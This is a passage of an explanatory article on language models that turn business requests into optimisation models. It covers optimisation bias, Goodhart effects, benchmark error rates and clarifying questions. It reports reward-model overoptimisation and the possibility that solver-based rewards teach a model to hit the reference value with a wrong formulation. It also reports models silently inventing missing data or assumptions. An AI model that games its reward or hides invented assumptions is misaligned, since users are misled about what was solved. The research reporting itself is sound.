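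Accepting only apparent improvements adds to the bias. Suppose a change really loses 10 and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 10. The system accepts the change only when the error is above 10, and those errors average about 15. The accepted change therefore shows an average gain of about 5. An agent that repeatedly revises an optimisation model and keeps whatever scores better could make the same error if its score is noisy.

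The false gains can be large. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated the placement of refugees in cities, a task for which several countries already use optimisation. In their simulation, no placement plan could beat random assignment. The standard method predicts each person's chance of a job in each city, optimises the placements and then uses predictions again to estimate the benefit. It produced an estimated employment gain of around 60%, within the range of 22% to 75% published for real programmes. Using separate data for planning and evaluation, the usual remedy, did not reliably remove the bias, because predictions can be systematically wrong as well as noisy. The study did not involve a language model, but a solver's reported profit has the same weakness because it comes from the formula the solver has just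 maximised.

### When a stronger search makes matters worse

For a small linear programme, the solver finds the exact optimum. On large problems, the amount of search can vary, because a solver may stop at a time limit and a reinforcement learner may train for longer or shorter. More search is better when the goal is faithful, apart from the extra computation, but whether it helps with a misread goal depends on the error.

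In the bakery example, if the objective is multiplied by 100, every step that raises the score also raises profit. If "maximise" is replaced by "minimise", every step makes the plan worse. If profit is replaced by revenue, a solver that moves from corner to corner might visit (10, 0), (30, 0), (20, 10) and (10, 15). Revenue rises from 400 to 1,200, 1,700 and 1,750, while profit rises from 200 to 600 and 700, then falls to 650. Stopping one corner earlier, at 97% of the maximum revenue, would have given the most profitable plan.

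Gao and colleagues (2023) found the same rise and fall when they optimised language models against a learned score that stood in for human preferences. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that an imperfect score can instead produce steady improvement or immediate decline.

If the errors are random, the outcome depends heavily on how common extreme errors are. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyses the simplest form of search, which generates N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. It assumes that the score is the true value plus an independent error, and that the true value has an upper limit. With normal errors, the true value of the winner keeps rising towards that limit as N grows, because extreme errors are so rare that an extreme score has to come partly from real quality. With errors from the Laplace distribution, where extremes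 are more common, the true value levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, where extremes are more common still, it eventually falls back to the average, because a huge score is then almost unrelated to quality.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved similar results when the true value has no upper limit. If errors are independent and not heavy-tailed, stronger optimisation can raise the true value without limit, but heavy-tailed errors can leave the result no better than it would be without optimisation. The scores they examined mostly seemed free of heavy tails. Extraction errors could well be heavy-tailed, because a misplaced decimal point or a wrong unit is rare but can make a number a thousand times too big.

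Kwa and colleagues also warn that errors are probably not independent of true value in practice. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, found that under their assumptions, this dependence doesn't change the basic result if neither the goal nor the error has a heavy tail. But Gui and colleagues give an example in which errors are normally distributed but largest on the worst options. A strong enough search then mostly finds bad options whose errors make them look good, and the result can be worse than a random pick. This example may be more relevant to goal extraction, because a plan that exploits a misreading can be both bad and greatly overrated.

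Gui and colleagues found that such failures were rare in the real data they examined. They tested 65 combinations of a task and a learned score, with 32 candidate answers per question, and the only failures were in code generation. In a separate experiment, they had a scoring model rate answers to 500 maths problems without seeing the questions. The top-rated answer was correct most often when it was chosen from 4 candidates, and about 6 percentage points less often when it was chosen from 256. Four scoring models that did see the questions showed no clear decline. The decline also disappeared when the researchers masked the question but kept its place in the input, so missing information wasn't the whole cause.

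A weaker search can therefore be safer when the goal is doubtful. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, a highly capable system with a fixed, misspecified objective tends towards catastrophe, while limiting its capability by the right amount gives valuable results. How much search is worthwhile also depends on how much information supports the goal. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied scores learned from M comparisons between pairs of answers. They measured optimisation by K, which is how far it moves a system from its starting behaviour. The achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it justifies only about twice as much optimisation.

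## How often the wrong problem is solved

To measure how often a solver receives the wrong problem, researchers use benchmarks that store a reference value for each problem, which is the optimal value the benchmark's creators recorded. For the bakery it would be 700. Researchers run the language model's program and compare its result with the reference value. A program that runs normally but returns a different value is a silent failure, as long as the reference value is right.

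Among programs that returned a solution, the share with a wrong value ranges from about 2% to over 99% in published results, depending on the language model and the problems.

### Two benchmarks, far apart

The highest rates come from RetailOpt-190, a benchmark from *ReLoop* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) in which a retailer must decide how much to order and when. A typical problem has three to five products, four to eight periods and 10 to 30 constraints on things like shelf life, storage space and delivery delays. The prompt contains all the numbers. The language model writes one program, and the solver gets 60 seconds. An answer counts as correct if its value is within 0.01% of the reference value, or within 1% for problems with minimum orders and pack sizes.

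DeepSeek-V3.2 produced a feasible solution for 91.1% of the 190 problems and a correct one for 0.5%, which is a single problem. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a feasible solution for 72.1% and a correct one for 22.6%. A solution counts as feasible if it satisfies the constraints in the model that the program built, so the plan may still sell expired stock. Allowing an error of 1% everywhere raises the correct shares only to 3.7% and 26.8%, so small numerical differences explain little of the gap between feasible and correct.

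These figures are less reliable than they look. The benchmark has 38 distinct problems, each with five sets of numbers, so one misreading can count five times. The reference formulation also depends on fine conventions, such as charging a holding cost only for stock that could still be sold in a later period. Lian and colleagues report that language models frequently charge it on expiring stock too. If a problem description doesn't specify which stock incurs the cost, the mismatch is closer to a difference of convention than to a misreading.

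*Right Answers, Costly Models* reports much lower rates. Eleven general-purpose language models each wrote programs for 561 tasks, including production planning, routing and packing. Of the 6,171 programs, 4,602 ended with the status "optimal", but 338 of those (7.3%) gave a value that differed from the correct one by more than one part in a million. The other 1,569 programs crashed or otherwise ended without that status, so visible failures outnumbered silent ones by more than four to one.

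Error rates varied widely around the average. Gemini 3.1 Pro was wrong in 10 of its 522 "optimal" runs (1.9%), GPT-5.5 in 4.9% and Qwen 3 32B in 15.2%. Of the five tested models with special training in optimisation modelling, two almost never reached "optimal". The other three gave a wrong value in 28% (OptMATH 32B), 37% (SIRL 32B) and 53% (LLMOPT) of their "optimal" results.

### Why the rates differ

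Both studies tested Claude Opus 4.6, and Lian and colleagues also tested it on MAMO-ComplexLP, an older set of shorter problems. The table compares its results on all three benchmarks. The last column shows the share of returned solutions with the wrong value.

| Benchmark | Problems | Returned a solution | Correct | Wrong among solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetailOpt-190 | 190 | 72.1% | 22.6% | 69% |
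| MAMO-ComplexLP | 203 | 94.1% | 70.4% | 25% |
| EfficientOpt (*Right Answers, Costly Models*) | 561 | 85.2% | 78.8% | 7.5% |

The language model is the same in every row, so the differences must come from the problems, the prompts and the scoring. Scoring for the EfficientOpt row counts only solutions with the status "optimal", while scoring for the other two counts any feasible solution.

The main cause is probably that the constraints interact. In a stock-planning problem, a short shelf life limits how much is worth storing, which pushes orders later, when they may conflict with delivery delays. The program has to capture all of these effects correctly to reach the reference value. If a language model writes each constraint correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will get every constraint right in 77% of problems with five constraints, but in only 36% of problems with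 20.

Errors are also easier to detect when constraints interact. Lian and colleagues designed their problems so that many constraints restrict the best plan at once, so leaving one out usually changes the optimal value. In problems with more slack, the same omission may go unnoticed. Some of the difference between benchmarks may therefore come from how many errors their scoring can catch.

EfficientOpt shows a similar pattern within one benchmark. On tasks that split into independent parts, the eleven models were right 93.9% of the time. Two other groups of tasks made up 9.1% of the benchmark but produced 32.2% of the wrong "optimal" results. One group consists mostly of problems in which two decisions are multiplied together, so the language model has to replace the product with extra variables and constraints. The other has only five tasks, with so many possible variables that the usual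 method adds them as needed, and 26 of its 41 "optimal" results were wrong.

Prompt length can't fully explain these errors, although longer descriptions give a language model more opportunities to miss a constraint. Claude Opus 4.6 made fewer silent errors on EfficientOpt than on MAMO-ComplexLP, even though EfficientOpt's prompts were longer. The median EfficientOpt prompt was roughly 700 to 900 tokens (pieces of words), depending on the model, while MAMO-ComplexLP prompts average about 459.

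How the language model receives the data may matter more. In RetailOpt-190, the model has to copy dozens of numbers from the prompt into its program. In EfficientOpt, it gets only a description of the input fields, and the test software supplies the numbers when the program runs, which removes copying errors. A program that misreads the structure of the data may also crash, which makes the failure visible. Neither study isolated the effect of how the data is supplied, so its size is unknown.

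Newer models tend to do better, with exceptions. On EfficientOpt, Qwen 3.6 27B had a wrong value in 6.4% of its "optimal" results, less than half the rate of the older and slightly larger Qwen 3 32B. But Qwen 3.6 Plus, from the same generation as the 27B model, had a wrong value in 15.1%.

A language model that can't write working code has few silent failures, because its programs don't return anything. Qwen3-32B, for example, produced no feasible solutions on RetailOpt-190. Better coding can therefore increase the number of silent failures. When Lian and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 step-by-step instructions and a repair procedure, it returned a feasible solution for every problem. Its accuracy rose from 22.6% to 31.1%, but the share of problems for which it returned a wrong solution also rose, from about 50% to 69%. Many of the programs that had previously crashed now returned a plausible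 plan for the wrong problem.

### Results from the newest models

*SLAI T-Rex-V2* (November 2026), from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, reports the accuracy of GPT-6.1-Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon on corrected versions of nine public benchmarks. Because the scores measure accuracy, a miss can be a crash or a silent failure. All three models scored between 98% and 100% on MAMO-EasyLP, the simplest set. They scored between 62% and 71% on IndustryOR, which contains industrial cases, though the corrected version has only 42 problems. On Bench4Opt, which has 344 problems, all three scored close to 60%.

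The researchers also built their own benchmark of 131 problems, most written by experts and none used in training. GPT-6.1-Sol solved 45.0% of these and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 44.3%. A correct solution can depend on whether a quantity is divisible, what resources are available at the start, or whether a cost applies to each task or to a resource that several tasks share. A language model can recognise the type of problem and still get one of these details wrong, which can change the objective or the set of feasible plans.

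Access to tools made a modest difference to these two models. On a harder subset of 93 problems, Claude Opus 5.5's score rose from 33.3% to 38.7% when it worked inside a coding agent, while GPT-6.1-Sol's fell from 34.4% to 33.3%. The subset consists of problems that at least one of three earlier models got wrong, so lower scores are expected.

A single attempt is also a noisy measure. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 26.9% of the harder problems on an average attempt, but 46.2% at least once in eight attempts. The published scores imply that GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each missed 11 of the 38 easier problems, all of which the three earlier models had solved. Someone who sends the same request twice may get a faithful optimisation model only once.

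### When the value matches but the model is wrong

All of these scores count a matching value as success, but an unfaithful model can return the right value, as the bakery model does when the school order is left out. A missing cost also goes undetected if it is zero in the test data, and so does writing "at most two" instead of "exactly two" if the best plan uses two anyway.

Suppose the bakery can sell only whole batches, but the language model writes a version of the problem that allows fractions. With 40 oven hours, both versions give a profit of 700. With 40.5 hours, the fractional version returns 19.5 batches of loaves and 10.5 of cakes, for a profit of 705, while the best plan in whole batches still earns 700. A benchmark that tests only the 40-hour case would miss the error.

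Li and colleagues had experts label 6,292 outputs. Of these, 4,788 matched the reference value, but the experts found an error in 580 of the matching outputs, or about one in eight. The rate was 1.0% for MiniMax-M2.5 and 5.1% for DeepSeek-v3.2. It was highest, at 31.1% (110 of 354), for ORLM, a specially trained 8-billion-parameter model.

Scoring models only on whether they reach the reference value can also change which one ranks first. SIRL matched the reference value on 90.3% of the problems, more than any other model in the group, but only 71.9% of its outputs were fully correct, which put it seventh. The solver-based rewards in SIRL's training could teach a model to reach the right number without always writing the right problem, though the study didn't test this explanation.

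Microsoft's OptiMind team reached a more reassuring result. Its experts checked 30 random outputs with matching values from the team's own trained model and found every formulation correct. A sample of 30 can't rule out a low error rate. If 9% of matching outputs were wrong, all 30 would still be correct about 6% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with the rates Li and colleagues found for the better general models, but not with 31%. The two groups may also have applied different standards, since Li and colleagues count redundant variables as errors even when the plan comes out the same.

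The definition of a match varies too. *COOPA* (2026), which presents a system of cooperating agents, accepts any value within 0.1 of the reference value, whatever the size of the numbers. This tolerance is strict for a profit of 700, but if the bakery recorded its profit in thousands, the right answer would be 0.70, and the plan from the reversed school order, worth 0.65, would pass.

### Faults in the benchmarks

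A mismatch isn't conclusive either, because many stored answers are wrong and many problem descriptions don't determine an answer. In 2025, Xiao and colleagues had 11 experts review seven benchmarks, and at least three people confirmed each fault. The OptiMind team's reviewers, all faculty members or doctoral students, went through three test sets four times over a month. The table shows the share of problems that each group found faulty, and the last column gives the most common faults according to the OptiMind team.

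| Benchmark | Xiao and colleagues | OptiMind team | Most common faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndustryOR | at least 54% | 50% | Wrong reference value (25%), ambiguity (11%) |
| MAMO-ComplexLP | at least 23.7% | 51% | Whole numbers or fractions (20%), wrong reference value (20%) |
| OptMATH | – | 41% | Missing data (29%), ambiguity (7%) |
| NL4Opt | at least 26.4% | – | – |
| NLP4LP | at least 21.7% | – | – |
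| MAMO-EasyLP | at least 8.1% | – | – |

The two groups agree closely on IndustryOR but not on MAMO-ComplexLP. Xiao and colleagues give only lower bounds, and the OptiMind team also counted problems that needed clarification, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

Some faults in the benchmarks are easy to confirm. In one OptMATH problem about medical supplies, city 6 has two units to spare, city 2 has one, city 3 needs two and city 0 needs one. Sending two units from city 6 to city 3 costs 1 per unit, and sending one from city 2 to city 0 costs 2, for a total of 4, but the benchmark recorded the minimum as 6. One IndustryOR problem had no objective, and another had a reference value of 472.3 even though no plan could meet its constraints. An OptMATH problem about assigning aircraft to routes listed only the first few costs, followed by "and so on".

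Other faults have no single right correction. In an IndustryOR problem, a company has 40 hours a week to make two products. Product A earns 30 and takes six hours, while product B earns 10 and takes three. The company must make at least three units of B for every unit of A. The description adds that A takes up four times as much storage space as B, and that the company can store at most four units of A. It leaves open whether B has to share that space and whether units must be whole. Each combination gives a different optimum:

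| | Fractions allowed | Whole units only |
|---|---|---|
| A and B share the storage space | 146.67 | 140 |
| The storage limit applies only to A | 160 | 150 |

The OptiMind team changed the benchmark's recorded answer from 146.67 to 160. The team presents the case as an example of confusion between whole numbers and fractions, but both answers come from plans with fractional units. They differ because they are based on different readings of the storage limit. A language model that required whole units would be marked wrong against both answers, whichever reading of the limit it used, even though its formulation might be reasonable.

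Cleaning up test sets can change scores by more than a new generation of models does. The OptiMind team tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, with the same method before and after correcting the three test sets, and its accuracy rose from 40–60% to 70–90%. Many of its apparent failures were therefore due to flaws in the benchmarks. Fairer marking accounts for only part of the increase, because the team also supplied missing data and added clarifying sentences, which made the requests easier to interpret correctly.

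Peran and colleagues instead describe published scores as "optimistic upper bounds" because the benchmarks contain so many errors. Wrong answers can inflate a score if a language model has learned to reproduce them. For example, LLMOPT's best reported score on NL4Opt is 97.3%, although Xiao and colleagues found faults in at least 26.4% of that benchmark. Unless its developers used a corrected copy, the model must have matched the stored answer on many faulty problems. But cleaning the benchmarks raised GPT-OSS-20B's scores considerably, so its published scores were too low.

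Training data contains similar faults. When the OptiMind team regenerated the answers to 2,700 training problems associated with IndustryOR, 602 differed from the originals. GPT-OSS-20B's average accuracy on the cleaned tests was 68.2% before any special training. Training on the original data lowered it to 57.9%, while training on the cleaned data instead raised it to 81.7%.

Even cleaned versions of the same benchmark aren't interchangeable. GPT-5 scored about 83% on the OptiMind team's repaired version of IndustryOR, where it had five turns to revise its program. The much newer GPT-6.1-Sol scored 62% on the 42-problem version in *SLAI T-Rex-V2*, with a single turn. Because the problems and the number of attempts both differ, these scores don't show that GPT-6.1-Sol is worse at modelling. An IndustryOR score is hard to interpret without knowing which version the researchers used.

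### General models and specialised methods

General-purpose frontier models now do about as well as systems built for optimisation modelling on problems with complete descriptions. The OptiMind team's specialised model, given a library of expert hints, beat GPT-5 without hints by one to three percentage points on two cleaned benchmarks but trailed it by about five on IndustryOR. The specialised system in *SLAI T-Rex-V2* solved 35.9% of the harder problems in a single attempt, against 34.4% for GPT-6.1-Sol, and led by about six points on the full set of 131. On EfficientOpt, all eleven general models beat all five specialised ones, although the specialised models were smaller or older than most of the general ones.

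These results are good evidence that a company with access to a frontier model doesn't need a specialised one for a clearly stated problem. They also make it unlikely that the faults in older benchmarks hide a general inability to write optimisation models, because a model that solves over 98% of MAMO-EasyLP can translate a simple, complete description.

On the harder problems from Shenzhen, however, the general and specialised models both failed about two times in three. A high score on a cleaned benchmark does not carry over directly to ordinary requests, because cleaning removes some of the difficulty that real users create. The OptiMind team filled in missing aircraft costs before running its tests and added sentences saying whether units had to be whole. A language model that receives the original request has to ask for those facts or make them up.

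## When the request leaves the goal incomplete

If a language model writes the school's order of at least 10 batches as x ≤ 10, it has misread the request, and anyone can find the mistake by comparing the two. Other requests don't fully specify the formal model. Suppose the bakery's owner had written only that the school "usually takes about 10 batches". One formal model could require 10 batches, another could charge a penalty for each missing batch, and a third could treat 10 as the most the school will buy. All three are consistent with the request, so rereading it won't show which one the owner wants. A language model that picks one without telling or asking the owner makes a silent assumption.

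### When a request is complete

Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Optimize*, give a test for completeness. Let P be the request and c any plausible way of filling in the business facts that P leaves open. Each c leads to a formulation structure φ(P, c), meaning an objective, variables and constraints. The request is complete if every plausible c leads to the same structure:

|{φ(P, c) : c is plausible}| = 1

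One of their examples is a courier who may or may not have to return to the depot. Suppose the depot is on a straight road, with one customer 2 km to the west and another 3 km to the east. If the courier must return, the trip is 10 km whichever customer comes first. If the courier can go home from the last stop, it is 7 km going west first and 8 km going east first. If a language model assumes a return trip without telling the user, the two routes tie, and the solver may pick the one that is 1 km longer for a courier who doesn't have to return.

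Another example is unmet demand. If a factory has 15,000 production hours, the request already implies an upper limit on production. Demand for 1,000 units is less clear, because customers might accept late delivery. Suppose the factory can make only 800 units this month. If all 1,000 are due now, the formal model is infeasible. If the rest can come late, the model needs a variable that carries 200 units into next month. If customers who can't buy now go elsewhere, the model must treat those 200 sales as lost. Users don't always make this distinction reliably either. Duan, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *Ask, Clarify, Optimize*, tested their inventory assistant on a simulated shop owner who sometimes confuses late sales with lost ones.

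A language model can add some missing constraints without asking the user. For example, it can add y ≥ 0 because no bakery makes a negative number of cakes. *The First Step of Decision Making* (She, Lu and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates faults that the text can resolve from those that need the user. A manager's budget of "approximately 80" may be wrong, but the wording doesn't reveal that the real budget is 100. If another sentence states the exact total, the system can correct the figure without asking. The researchers planted 1,128 errors in their test descriptions, and the text was enough to correct 533 of them, or 47%.

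### Do language models ask?

Ge and colleagues built a benchmark called OR-Clarify to test whether language models ask about missing information. They took complete optimisation tasks and randomly hid about half of the eligible facts about the objective, constraints and modelling assumptions. They left the numbers visible and didn't hide anything that the remaining text implied. This produced 100 cases with 178 hidden facts. Of these, 158 are core facts, such as whether a route is open or closed, or whether unmet demand carries a penalty. The other 20 are finer points, such as whether a vehicle's schedule can run past midnight.

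An agent reads the incomplete request and questions a simulated user, a language model that has been given the hidden facts but answers only what the agent asks. The agent can declare itself ready to model at any time, and the conversation lasts at most 20 turns. The agent earns credit for a fact only if it asks about that fact specifically, not through a vague catch-all question. It asks ordinary questions in the open format, while in the choice format it offers three possible answers and the user can write in a different one.

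Claude Opus 4.8 did best in both formats, but it recovered every core fact in only 58.3% of runs. DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5 did worse, and GLM-5.1 had the lowest rate, 43.4% in the choice format. Across the four models and both formats, the agents averaged 0.42 to 0.71 silent assumptions per run. All four developers have since released newer models, which may do better.

These rates measure how often an agent goes ahead without confirming a fact, not how often it would then solve the wrong problem. Ge and colleagues didn't build the resulting models, and some unconfirmed assumptions are correct. For example, an agent that always assumes a courier returns to the depot will be right for many courier companies.

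### Keeping a list of gaps

Ge and colleagues also designed a method called InterOPT, which separates finding gaps from choosing questions. At each turn, the language model checks the request and the conversation for missing business facts that could change the formal model. It looks for six kinds of gaps, including trade-offs between goals, time boundaries and rules that might be only preferences. It can add up to three gaps per turn to a running list.

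In a second step, the language model decides whether to ask a question or stop. If it decides to ask, it drafts three questions, each tied to an open gap on the list when there is one. A selector, another call to the same model, then picks one of them. It gives priority to questions that could change the objective, then to those about constraints and what there is to decide. After asking the question, the system changes that gap's status from "open" to "asked".

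The table shows the results with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the agent. ReadyGate adds a reviewer that can reject the agent's decision to stop. ORPilot is an existing optimisation assistant whose interview stage Ge and colleagues adapted for the test.

| Format | Method | Runs with every core fact | Silent assumptions per run | Questions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Agent alone | 47.2% | 0.68 | 3.2 |
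| Open | ReadyGate | 49.4% | 0.42 | 5.6 |
| Open | InterOPT | 53.8% | 0.56 | 4.8 |
| Open | ORPilot interview | 58.3% | 0.27 | 4.9 |
| Choice | Agent alone | 50.6% | 0.69 | 2.4 |
| Choice | ReadyGate | 51.7% | 0.61 | 2.9 |
| Choice | InterOPT | 67.5% | 0.37 | 10.0 |

InterOPT clearly helps in the choice format, but it asks roughly ten questions to find an average of 1.8 hidden facts. Compared with the agent alone, it asks roughly 45 more questions for each additional run that recovers every core fact. In the open format, ORPilot's interview recovers more than InterOPT with almost the same number of questions. A structured list of gaps is therefore useful but isn't the only way to improve questioning.

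Finding the gaps seems to matter more than choosing between questions. Without the search for gaps, InterOPT's score in the open format fell to 46.0%, slightly below the agent alone. With the search but without the step that chooses between questions, it scored 50.6% and asked about twice as many questions.

The number of silent assumptions can also fall without the agent learning anything. Ge and colleagues don't count a silent assumption if the agent lists the issue as unresolved when it stops, even though the fact is still missing. This may partly explain why ReadyGate cut silent assumptions by more than a third in the open format while recovering only slightly more facts. Still, a list of unresolved issues is more useful to the owner than a hidden guess.

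### Why agents stop too early

In the open format, InterOPT's agent stopped before it had enough information in 203 of 500 runs (40.6%). It declared itself ready in 98.8% of runs and used 5.5 turns on average, so the 20-turn limit didn't cause the early stops.

InterOPT's agent can stop while gaps in the request are still open. A gap also comes off the open list once the agent has asked about it, even if the answer didn't resolve it. An empty list doesn't prove that the request is complete, because the search may have missed a gap. ReadyGate's reviewer raised the share of complete runs by only one or two percentage points, perhaps because it can overlook the same gaps as the agent.

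She and colleagues had more success with a separate check, run before any conversation starts, of whether the text supports every correction. Their verifier, which runs on GPT-5.5, flagged 286 of the 323 descriptions that needed the user's help and wrongly accepted the other 37. It also sent 34 of the 91 sufficient descriptions for unnecessary questions. Its accuracy was 82.9%, modestly above the 78.0% that always asking would achieve given how many of the descriptions were insufficient.

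When the researchers combined saved results from each stage, asking the simulated user questions raised the share of problems with the right optimal value from 47.1% to 73.2%. The simulated user followed fixed rules, so real conversations could go worse.

When an agent adds new answers to a request, it can also damage parts that were already right. For example, it might correct the bakery's oven hours but drop the school's order while rewriting the request. In one test, She and colleagues removed the instructions that told the agent to preserve existing content. The agent still corrected 99.4% of the individual facts, but only 84.0% of the full descriptions were right. With the instructions, an average of 92.9% were right over five runs. That score varied by several points between runs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

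Agents also tend to stop asking questions once they start programming. In *OR-License*, whose 31 tasks come from paid client projects, agents can question a simulated client at any stage. Depending on the model, they asked 86.7% to 98.3% of their questions before writing any solver code. Only 10.6% to 37.0% of these early questions were confirmed to have resolved a specific problem. The rate was about 71% for questions that Hy4 preview, a Tencent model, asked when it had a complete solution that hadn't yet passed its own checks. The comparison favours late questions, which are rare and usually respond to a known problem, whereas many early ones are routine requests for rules. But it suggests that some gaps only become visible once there is a draft solution.

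### Missing numbers

Ge and colleagues' definition covers the structure of the formal model, so a request can meet the definition and still lack a price or a capacity. Language models often fill such gaps. Microsoft's OptiMind team noticed that OpenAI's o-series reasoning models made up reasonable values for missing data while writing a formulation.

The team used this habit to repair incomplete training problems. One problem had six types of aircraft and seven routes, but its description gave only three of the 42 operating costs. In the completed version, the first aircraft costs 3,555, 3,666, 3,777, 3,888 and 3,999 on the five routes with no stated cost. The second aircraft has the same five costs. These values are about the right size, and a training problem only needs a definite answer, but an airline that followed a plan based on them would be choosing aircraft according to an arbitrary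 pattern.

Duan and colleagues try to prevent such inventions with a table of the quantities their inventory assistant needs, including holding cost, delivery time and maximum order. Every entry starts as "undefined", and the system calls the optimiser only when the table is complete and consistent. This works because inventory problems need a predictable set of inputs. In a general-purpose system, the numbers needed vary with the request, so they can't all be listed in advance.

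Sadeghi, Smith and Del Rey Fernández (2026), in *SAILOR*, therefore look for guessed numbers after the language model has written the solver program. The language model lists the values it had to guess, and the system extracts every number from the code and checks whether it appears in the request. For each guess, the system initially allows a range from one hundredth of the value to one hundred times the value. It then changes the number within that range and solves the problem again to see how strongly the result reacts. Questions are ranked by

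expected reduction in uncertainty × (0.5 + 0.5s)

where s, between 0 and 1, measures the number's importance to the current model. When the user answers, the system puts the value into the code and runs the solver again.

The researchers tested this on 1,723 benchmark problems after hiding some of the most influential numbers. On NL4LP, a set of moderately difficult linear programmes, the share of problems where the system's answer matched the reference value rose from 16.3% without questions to 87.6% with an average of 1.4 questions. On MAMO-ComplexLP, it rose from 5.7% to 27.0% with 5.7 questions. Missing numbers are only part of the difficulty there, since the system matched the reference value on just 46.0% of problems even with complete descriptions.

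The order of the questions made almost no difference. Ignoring the importance scores lowered the average across benchmarks from 66.4% to 66.1%, so the released software leaves them out by default. Replacing GPT-5.3-Codex with the much weaker GPT-4o-mini cut the NL4LP result to 44.4%. SAILOR can replace a wrong number but can't add a constraint that the language model left out.

The simulated user was also unusually helpful. Even when the system asked only whether a number was above or below a threshold, the user gave the exact value. Real owners may not know their overtime cost, or may give it in the wrong units.

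Sadeghi and colleagues warn that matching the reference value doesn't show that the system has recovered the intended decision. Suppose the bakery's system records a profit of 10 on a batch of loaves and 40 on a batch of cakes, instead of 20 and 30. The solver then returns (10, 15) with a profit of 700, which matches the reference value. But the right plan is (20, 10), and (10, 15) actually earns 650.

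A language model can work out some missing numbers from data instead of asking the user. In the benchmark *NLData2Opt* (2026), the model must calculate missing values from a separate dataset or predict future ones, while ignoring irrelevant columns. If the bakery has sales records, estimating next week's demand from them may be better than asking the owner to guess.

### Conflicting goals

A request can name its goals and still not determine an objective. One IndustryOR problem called for "minimizing costs and maximizing coverage area", and the cheapest plan rarely covers the most. Suppose a phone company has three options for its towers:

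| Plan | Cost | Population covered |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 60% |
| B | 150,000 | 80% |
| C | 250,000 | 90% |

Each plan is nondominated, meaning that no other plan is at least as good on both goals and better on one. Going from A to B costs 2,500 per extra percentage point of coverage, and going from B to C costs 10,000. The best choice is therefore A if a point is worth less than 2,500 to the company, B if it is worth between 2,500 and 10,000, and C if it is worth more. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* that choosing among nondominated options requires information about preferences. That information can't be calculated from the table.

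A language model that has to produce one objective might minimise cost minus coverage, with equal weights. If it measures cost in thousands, plan A has the lowest score, at 100 − 60 = 40. If it measures cost in millions, plan C has the lowest, at 0.25 − 90 = −89.75. The choice of unit therefore determines how the company trades cost against coverage. Li and colleagues list this among their error types and note that a badly scaled weight can make one goal practically irrelevant.

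Using weights can also rule out reasonable options. A plan that costs 220,000 and covers 85% is nondominated too, but B or C scores better under any weights. The company would find it by asking for the cheapest plan that covers at least 85%.

Boresta and colleagues tried using language models from the Qwen3.5 family to supply the weights by playing the people affected. In one experiment, models in the roles of patient, physician and operations manager chose between pairs of plans for an emergency department. Their choices depended largely on which plan came first. After accounting for order, the plans' waiting times and opening hours helped to predict the choice for only two of the six combinations of model and role. In another experiment, agents in different roles rated the goals of an outpatient clinic, and discussion among them could erase the differences between roles. Larger models might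 be more consistent, but that alone wouldn't give them the authority to decide how long patients should wait.

The people responsible for the outcome should decide how to complete the goal, preferably after hearing from those it affects. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) report in *Let's Have a Conversation* that an attempt to change school start times in Boston with optimisation failed because the people involved felt excluded. But people often can't say in advance how much weight they give each goal. A principal may know that families dislike earlier starts but not how much extra bus cost would be worth accepting to avoid them.

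Drossman and colleagues studied a small version of San Francisco's scheduling problem, with ten schools and three possible start times. Language models played principals, parents and officials, each with a hidden formula for how much they liked a schedule. They ended up with their best possible schedule in 65% of conversations when they could react to proposals, compared with 17% when they had only one exchange, even if they tried to state everything that mattered at the start.

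*ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) applies the same idea to assigning couriers to orders at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway. The user looks at a solution and asks in ordinary language for a change, such as a lower cost, and the language model turns the request into new weights or limits for the optimiser. The model can't change the constraints that define the problem, so a misunderstood preference leads to an unwanted compromise but not to a plan that breaks the rules. Such misunderstandings occurred in the courier tests, and Ceyhan recommends showing users the weights and limits so that they can correct them.

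## Goals written for planners and as reward functions

Planners and reinforcement learners take goals in different notations from mathematical solvers, and the notation affects which errors occur and how easy they are to spot. In the planning language PDDL, a goal is a list of facts that must be true when the plan ends, whereas a reward function scores behaviour as it happens.

### A goal with a block missing

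In Blocks World, a classic test problem for planners, a robot hand moves one block at a time. Suppose blocks a, b and c are on the table, and the request is for a tower with a at the top, b in the middle and c at the bottom. The PDDL goal is:

`(:goal (and (on a b) (on b c)))`

The shortest plan has four actions: pick up b, stack it on c, pick up a, stack it on b. If the language model forgets block c, the goal becomes:

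`(:goal (on a b))`

The planner now returns two actions: pick up block a and stack it on block b. This plan is valid, but it builds a tower of two blocks and leaves block c on the table.

The planner can leave anything the goal doesn't mention in any state. Four arrangements satisfy the shorter goal, because c can be on the table, in the hand, on top of a or underneath b, and only the last is the requested tower. If b had already been on top of c at the start, the planner would have built the right tower from the faulty goal by luck, just as the bakery's best plan happens to cover the school's order.

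A planner that looks for short plans usually leaves a block that was omitted from the goal where it is, unless the block is in the way. In Dantzig's diet, by contrast, the objective rewarded adding more and more salt.

### How Planetarium compares two planning problems

To measure such errors, researchers need to know whether a generated problem is equivalent to the correct one. Comparing the text doesn't work, because there are many ways to write the same goal. For example, a language model might add that c is on the table, that nothing is on top of a and that the hand is empty. All three facts must be true once the tower is complete, so adding them doesn't change the goal.

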